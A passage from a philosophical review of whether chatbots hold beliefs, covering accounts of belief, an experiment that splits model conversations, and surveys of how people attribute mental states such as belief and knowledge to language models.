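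Superficial accounts take believing to be a stable pattern of responses, so they tend to favour whichever candidate behaves most consistently. The same weights can produce answers in the character of a modern astronomer or of Aristotle, so on many subjects they have no stable pattern. A single conversation is usually more consistent, and a stretch of it under one persona may be more consistent still. If one model replaced another and the answers continued as before, a superficialist would have no reason to count a second believer.

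Deep accounts start with where the relevant states are, and a chatbot has them in two places. Its information about the Earth's orbit is in the weights, which every conversation shares, while what a user said ten minutes ago is in the stored activations of one conversation. A representationalist could treat the running conversation as the believer, since it uses both. But the assistant and a role-played Aristotle would then use the same stored record of the solar system, and the representationalist would need to explain why only the assistant's use of it counts as believing.

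### Splitting a conversation

Smolin and Wilder found that one number per case could predict a strong model's answers. They also tested whether that number belongs to the model or to the conversation, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each of their three settings. Each model reasoned about each case five separate times, considering, for example, how likely a player was to be a werewolf, without being told to give a number. Smolin and Wilder then made five copies of each stretch of reasoning and had the model continue each copy by giving a probability, which produced 750 answers per model in each setting.

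About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which stretch of reasoning the copy had started with. Suppose two copies that started with one stretch of reasoning answer 20 and 40 per cent, and two that started with another answer 40 and 60 per cent. The variance of the four answers is 200, and the variance of the two averages, 30 and 50, is 100, so the reasoning accounts for half. This share doesn't measure how widely the answers varied. If they had all fallen between 29 and 31 per cent, the difference between conversations would hardly matter.

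A second test suggests that it does matter. Smolin and Wilder collected 20 stretches of reasoning per case and asked all 16 of their questions after each. Other answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted a model's answer better, sometimes much better, than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, though those usually helped too. The weights therefore seem to start every conversation with similar views, which then diverge as the model reasons. An interpretationist has reason to attribute some beliefs to the model in general and others only to particular conversations.

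The other half of the variation arose after the split. The five copies had the same weights and the same text, so they were in essentially the same internal state when they split, yet they then gave different probabilities. A representationalist can't explain these differences by what the copies had stored at that point, but a dispositionalist can say that all five had the same disposition to answer within a range.

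### Beliefs that last one conversation

Suppose Cynthia tells a chatbot that there are four bottles of lager in her fridge door. The chatbot suggests a beer batter and, when she mentions that six friends are coming, points out that there won't be a bottle each. She then closes the conversation, and the chatbot, which has no memory outside it, retains nothing.

On a superficial account, this can be a belief. A snowflake is fragile even if it melts a minute later, and people have many beliefs that they soon lose, such as that a car is coming. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* include stability unless new evidence comes up, and whether the chatbot meets this condition depends on which entity is supposed to hold the belief. If it is the conversation, the belief lasts as long as the believer does. If it is the assistant persona across all conversations, the belief disappears when the conversation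 ends, without any evidence against it, and was never present in the persona's other conversations. Even within one conversation, a view that flips with every change of speaker, as in the argument about consciousness, is too unstable to count.

A representationalist can also accept short-lived beliefs, if the stored activations represent the lager and guide the advice about batter and guests. But if Cynthia leaves for an hour, the service may delete the stored activations and rebuild them from the transcript when she returns. Beckmann and Butlin think we could see this as one mind whose states are interrupted and then restored, since the same model rebuilds them almost exactly. During that hour, though, only the transcript records the lager, so a strong representationalist might say that the chatbot has no belief about the lager until it processes the text again.

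Psychofunctionalists have the most reason for doubt, because a state that lasts for one conversation has little time to strengthen as the proposed laws require. Psychologists also distinguish long-term memory from working memory, which people use to hold a phone number until they dial it. A psychofunctionalist might decide that the chatbot holds the fact about the lager in much the same way, and that this is too temporary to be a belief.

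## How people attribute belief to chatbots

People attribute beliefs to chatbots much as they do to one another, on the basis of words and actions. A user who says that a chatbot "thinks I live in Leeds" rarely asks whether the believer is a persona, a conversation or a set of weights. Both sides of the dispute about belief start from this everyday practice, though Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum then revise it in light of scientific findings.

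### Whether the ordinary concept is deep

*Defending Minimal Non-Realism* (Posłajko, 2026) argues that the ordinary concept of belief has two parts. First, people apply the word by superficial criteria. They hear Cynthia offer a guest a beer, see her walk to the fridge, and conclude that she believes there is beer in it. If that were all there was to the concept, Posłajko thinks, dispositionalists would be mostly right about it. But people then infer that something stored in her mind caused her to act once the circumstances were right. Similarly, people recognise a tiger by its stripes and assume that something inside it makes it a tiger.

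Posłajko's main evidence is that people say someone acted "because" of a belief. Schwitzgebel's example of the fragile glass was meant to show that this is no evidence. Posłajko replies to another critic's examples, such as that 7 is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it. He says that such explanations hold a priori, whereas whether a belief led to an action is contingent. This reply works for the number but not for the glass, since it is also contingent whether a glass broke because it was fragile or because somebody took a sledgehammer to it.

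In *Beliefs as inner causes*, Curry (2018) finds no good evidence that ordinary people think of beliefs as internal states that cause behaviour. Many psychologists assume that they do and cite Davidson in support, but Curry considers Davidson's argument unsound and says that recent experiments fit Ryle's alternative well. In later work, Curry distinguishes the beliefs people attribute to each other in daily life from those that some cognitive scientists posit as parts of a mechanism. A theory of the second kind of belief has to explain how beliefs produce behaviour. A theory of everyday belief may not have to, because everyday attributors care about a person's whole pattern of activity. The philosopher Christopher Gauker moves even further from the inner-cause view by treating belief attribution as a way of making an assertion on someone's behalf. On that view, a user who says that the chatbot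 thinks the museum opens at nine is speaking for the chatbot, and need not be guessing how it works internally.

There may also be no single ordinary concept of belief. *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)* (Kalis, 2026) reviews anthropological work on communities where people understand one another but hardly ever talk about inner states. Posłajko accepts that practices vary and speculates that the idea of hidden mental causes may be peculiar to Western culture.

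Schwitzgebel takes a middle position. He agrees with Posłajko that people tend to treat beliefs as separately stored causes, and with Curry and Gauker that people also think of belief superficially, especially in beings whose deep structure is different or missing. Philosophers can make the concept precise in either direction, and he thinks they should choose the more useful one. This seems the most reasonable view, since there is little evidence for either extreme. It also means that neither side can win the argument about chatbots just by appealing to what people ordinarily mean by "belief".

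### Knowing things and holding beliefs

Surveys about chatbots rarely ask about belief. An exception is Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, they asked 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI to rate language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). In August 2025, they asked 604 people about ten of these. They sorted the capacities by which ones people tended to rate alike. "Knowing things" and "holding beliefs" ended up in different groups, with very different average ratings:

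| Capacities | November 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing things, remembering things, reasoning about things, doing computations, having intelligence | 5.58 | 5.22 |
| Holding beliefs, having thoughts, having intentions, having free will, being self-aware | 2.14 | 2.19 |

This result is odd to philosophers, most of whom think that knowing something requires believing it. The ratings are averages for whole groups, so the rating for "holding beliefs" alone may have been somewhat higher or lower. The phrase may also have misled people, since it suggests religious or political convictions. Someone could deny that a chatbot holds beliefs and still say that it thinks Paris is the capital of France. People also distinguish knowing from believing when they judge humans. In experiments published in 2013, Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel described a nervous student who writes the right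 date in an exam while feeling that she is guessing. More people said that she knew the date than that she believed it.

Another possibility is that people think only an independent agent can have beliefs. Chen and colleagues informally call the second group "emotional", but the items in the table have more to do with being an independent agent than with emotion.

Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found a similar division among 529 people. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though below adults. For experience, they rated it below everything except robots.

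Most other surveys ask about consciousness. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes one from 2024 in which Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked people how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two thirds gave an answer above zero. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters 2026) reports that most people in this survey claimed ChatGPT was conscious, but people who thought it extremely unlikely would also have answered above zero. In the 2025 Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. They seemed to be responding mainly to adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, and less to expressions of empathy.

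None of these figures can be used as a measure of how many people attribute beliefs to chatbots. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish attributions of experience from attributions of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. Both kinds are relevant to belief on a liberal dispositionalist account, but the answers about consciousness are irrelevant on a behaviourist or representationalist one.

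### Telling people how chatbots work

If people think belief depends on inner mechanism, learning how a chatbot works should affect whether they attribute belief to it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, most participants first watched one of three short videos about language models. One presented the models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools and gave tips on using them. The third presented them as companions and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend who truly cares.

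In the first study, only the companion video changed the ratings of mental capacities. People who saw it rated the full "emotional" group of capacities at 2.15 on average, compared with 1.62 for everyone else, and the "cognitive" group at 5.00, compared with 4.47. The explanation of next-word prediction had no clear effect on either set of ratings. Stone also varied whether a news story described language models with computational or humanlike metaphors, and found no effect on the capacities people attributed to the models.

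This modestly supports a superficial reading of the ordinary concept of belief. But ratings for the group that included belief were already close to the bottom of the scale, so the machine video could hardly have lowered them. Next-word prediction is also compatible with having stored beliefs, so somebody who thinks of beliefs as inner causes might see no reason in the video to change their mind. A better experiment would describe two chatbots that always give the same answers. One would use a single stored record of where Paris is for every question about the city, and the other would look up each answer in a huge table. Posłajko's reading would gain support if people said that only the first chatbot believed anything about Paris, while Curry's would gain support if they treated the two alike.

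Such descriptions need careful wording. Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma found in *Zombie Intuitions* (2021) that people judge a philosophical zombie differently when the experimenter calls it a "duplicate". The word "zombie" seems to bring in associations from horror films that the description is supposed to rule out.

### Whether people mean it

People sometimes attribute mental states without meaning it literally. A driver may say that the satnav thinks the car is in a field. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls an attribution "ironic" if the speaker doesn't mean it literally, as when we discuss what a character in a novel wants, and "unironic" if the speaker would stand by it on reflection. Attributions are most clearly unironic when people take risks because of them. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's LaMDA model was conscious and sought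 a lawyer to represent it, and he lost his job. But many chatbot users are partly playing, or don't know how seriously they mean what they say.

Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that people could have when they say the same sentence about a chatbot's consciousness, and thinks much of his discussion applies to other mental states. The makers of the companion chatbot Replika advertise that it "cares", while a help page says that it isn't sentient. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected, and a member of a fan forum may say something out of loyalty to the group. People can also accept a claim as a working assumption without judging it to be true. A programmer might find a bug faster by assuming that a coding agent "thinks" a file is missing, without having an opinion about whether it thinks anything.

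Surveys can't easily separate these attitudes because they rely on what people say. Peters suggests also looking at other reactions, such as guilt after insulting a chatbot. Dispositionalists approach any belief this way. Someone who says that chatbots have beliefs, but never relies on this in reasoning, may be at best an in-between case of believing it. However, reactions are harder to interpret as signs that people attribute belief to a chatbot than as signs that they attribute consciousness to it. Someone who thinks a chatbot can suffer has a reason to treat it kindly, but it is less obvious what someone should do differently if they think it believes Paris is the capital of France.

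Chen and colleagues measured one kind of behaviour in their second study. People answered factual questions after seeing answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Those who had seen the companion video agreed with Theta 76.6 per cent of the time, and those who had seen the machine video agreed 75.1 per cent of the time. The companion video raised people's ratings of a model's mind, but it did not make them follow the model's answers significantly more often. The ratings may still have been sincere, since people can attribute beliefs to somebody without trusting them.

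### The nursing robot and the lost asterisk

Schwitzgebel expects practical needs to change how people use the word "belief". His example of a nursing robot that looks for pills in the drawer where it left them is a version of the false-belief task that psychologists give to young children. A child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave the room, then sees another person move the toy. To predict where the first person will look, the child has to consider that person's false belief. Nurses would need to reason about the robot in the same way. They would also want a quick way to distinguish a robot that will go straight to the right drawer from one that must search the room.

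A careful speaker could say that the robot believes\* the pills are in the drawer. Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce. After a while, "believes" would no longer sound like an analogy when applied to a robot, and asking whether the robot *really* believes would seem like a philosopher's quibble. He also expects experts to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time, which would give everyone else a reason to prefer a word whose use doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious.

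People already seem willing to say that a chatbot "knows" something, but there is less sign that they are willing to say it "believes" something. In Chen and colleagues' surveys, the average for the group of survey items that included belief hardly changed over nine months, and the average for the group that included knowledge fell slightly. But survey respondents don't need the word "believes" for a practical task, such as finding pills. People who work alongside robots will have more use for it, and they may well say "thinks" long before they say "believes".

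### From usage to fact

Suppose that in twenty years everyone says that robots believe things. It is a further question whether everyone would be right.

Posłajko's theory seems to make this easy. His minimal non-realism is a mild form of anti-realism about belief. On this view, beliefs exist, and it can be true that Cynthia has one, but believers in a given proposition don't form a natural kind. He compares them to heads of state, who really exist but may share little besides the title, since some are figureheads and others near-dictators. Predators, however, share many features besides hunting. Posłajko sees no good evidence that people who share a belief have other surprising things in common. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would offer their laws of belief as evidence, though some of those laws now look weaker than they did. Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, objects that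 the reasons to think socially constructed beliefs exist are also reasons to think they are real.

If belief has no hidden nature, nothing inside a robot could show that people were mistaken to extend the word "belief" to robots. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks that Posłajko should welcome this usage. Posłajko finds this too hasty, because he wants to be able to say that some systems only seem to have beliefs. He imagines a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner that answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and uses its "beliefs" to pursue aims that others have set. He doubts that it is a true believer, because it has no plans or motivations of its own. This fits the survey result that people rate belief much as they rate intentions and free will. But it is a demanding requirement, since a soldier who only carried out orders would still believe that the bridge was mined.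 Posłajko adds that people should ask whether extending the word to robots would serve their social and moral aims, which is a question about how to use the word rather than about what robots are like.

A deep theorist can accept Schwitzgebel's prediction and deny that it bears on whether robots believe. English speakers used to call whales fish, and zoologists corrected them. If "belief" names a psychological kind, cognitive scientists could likewise find that robots don't belong to it, however convenient the word had become. Posłajko's account of the ordinary concept would help the deep theorist. If people who call a robot a believer also infer that it has a stored inner cause of the right sort, researchers could show that they are wrong.

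Schwitzgebel doesn't infer that robots will have beliefs in the present sense of the word. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living, and it came to apply to machines because its meaning changed. He thinks "belief" will change in the same way. Until then, a robot without experience would be at best an in-between believer, even if it was a perfect example of a believer\*.

Whether the meaning had changed would depend on what else people inferred. If nurses said that the robot believed the pills were in the drawer, and assumed nothing about its feelings, they would be using "believes" to mean roughly what "believes\*" means now. If they also assumed that the robot would feel surprised to find the drawer empty, the word would have kept much of its old meaning, and they might be wrong about the robot. Chen and colleagues' companion video gives some reason to expect this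 mistake. It raised people's ratings even when the researchers excluded the five capacities it mentioned, so people who heard that a model understands and cares also credited it with other capacities.
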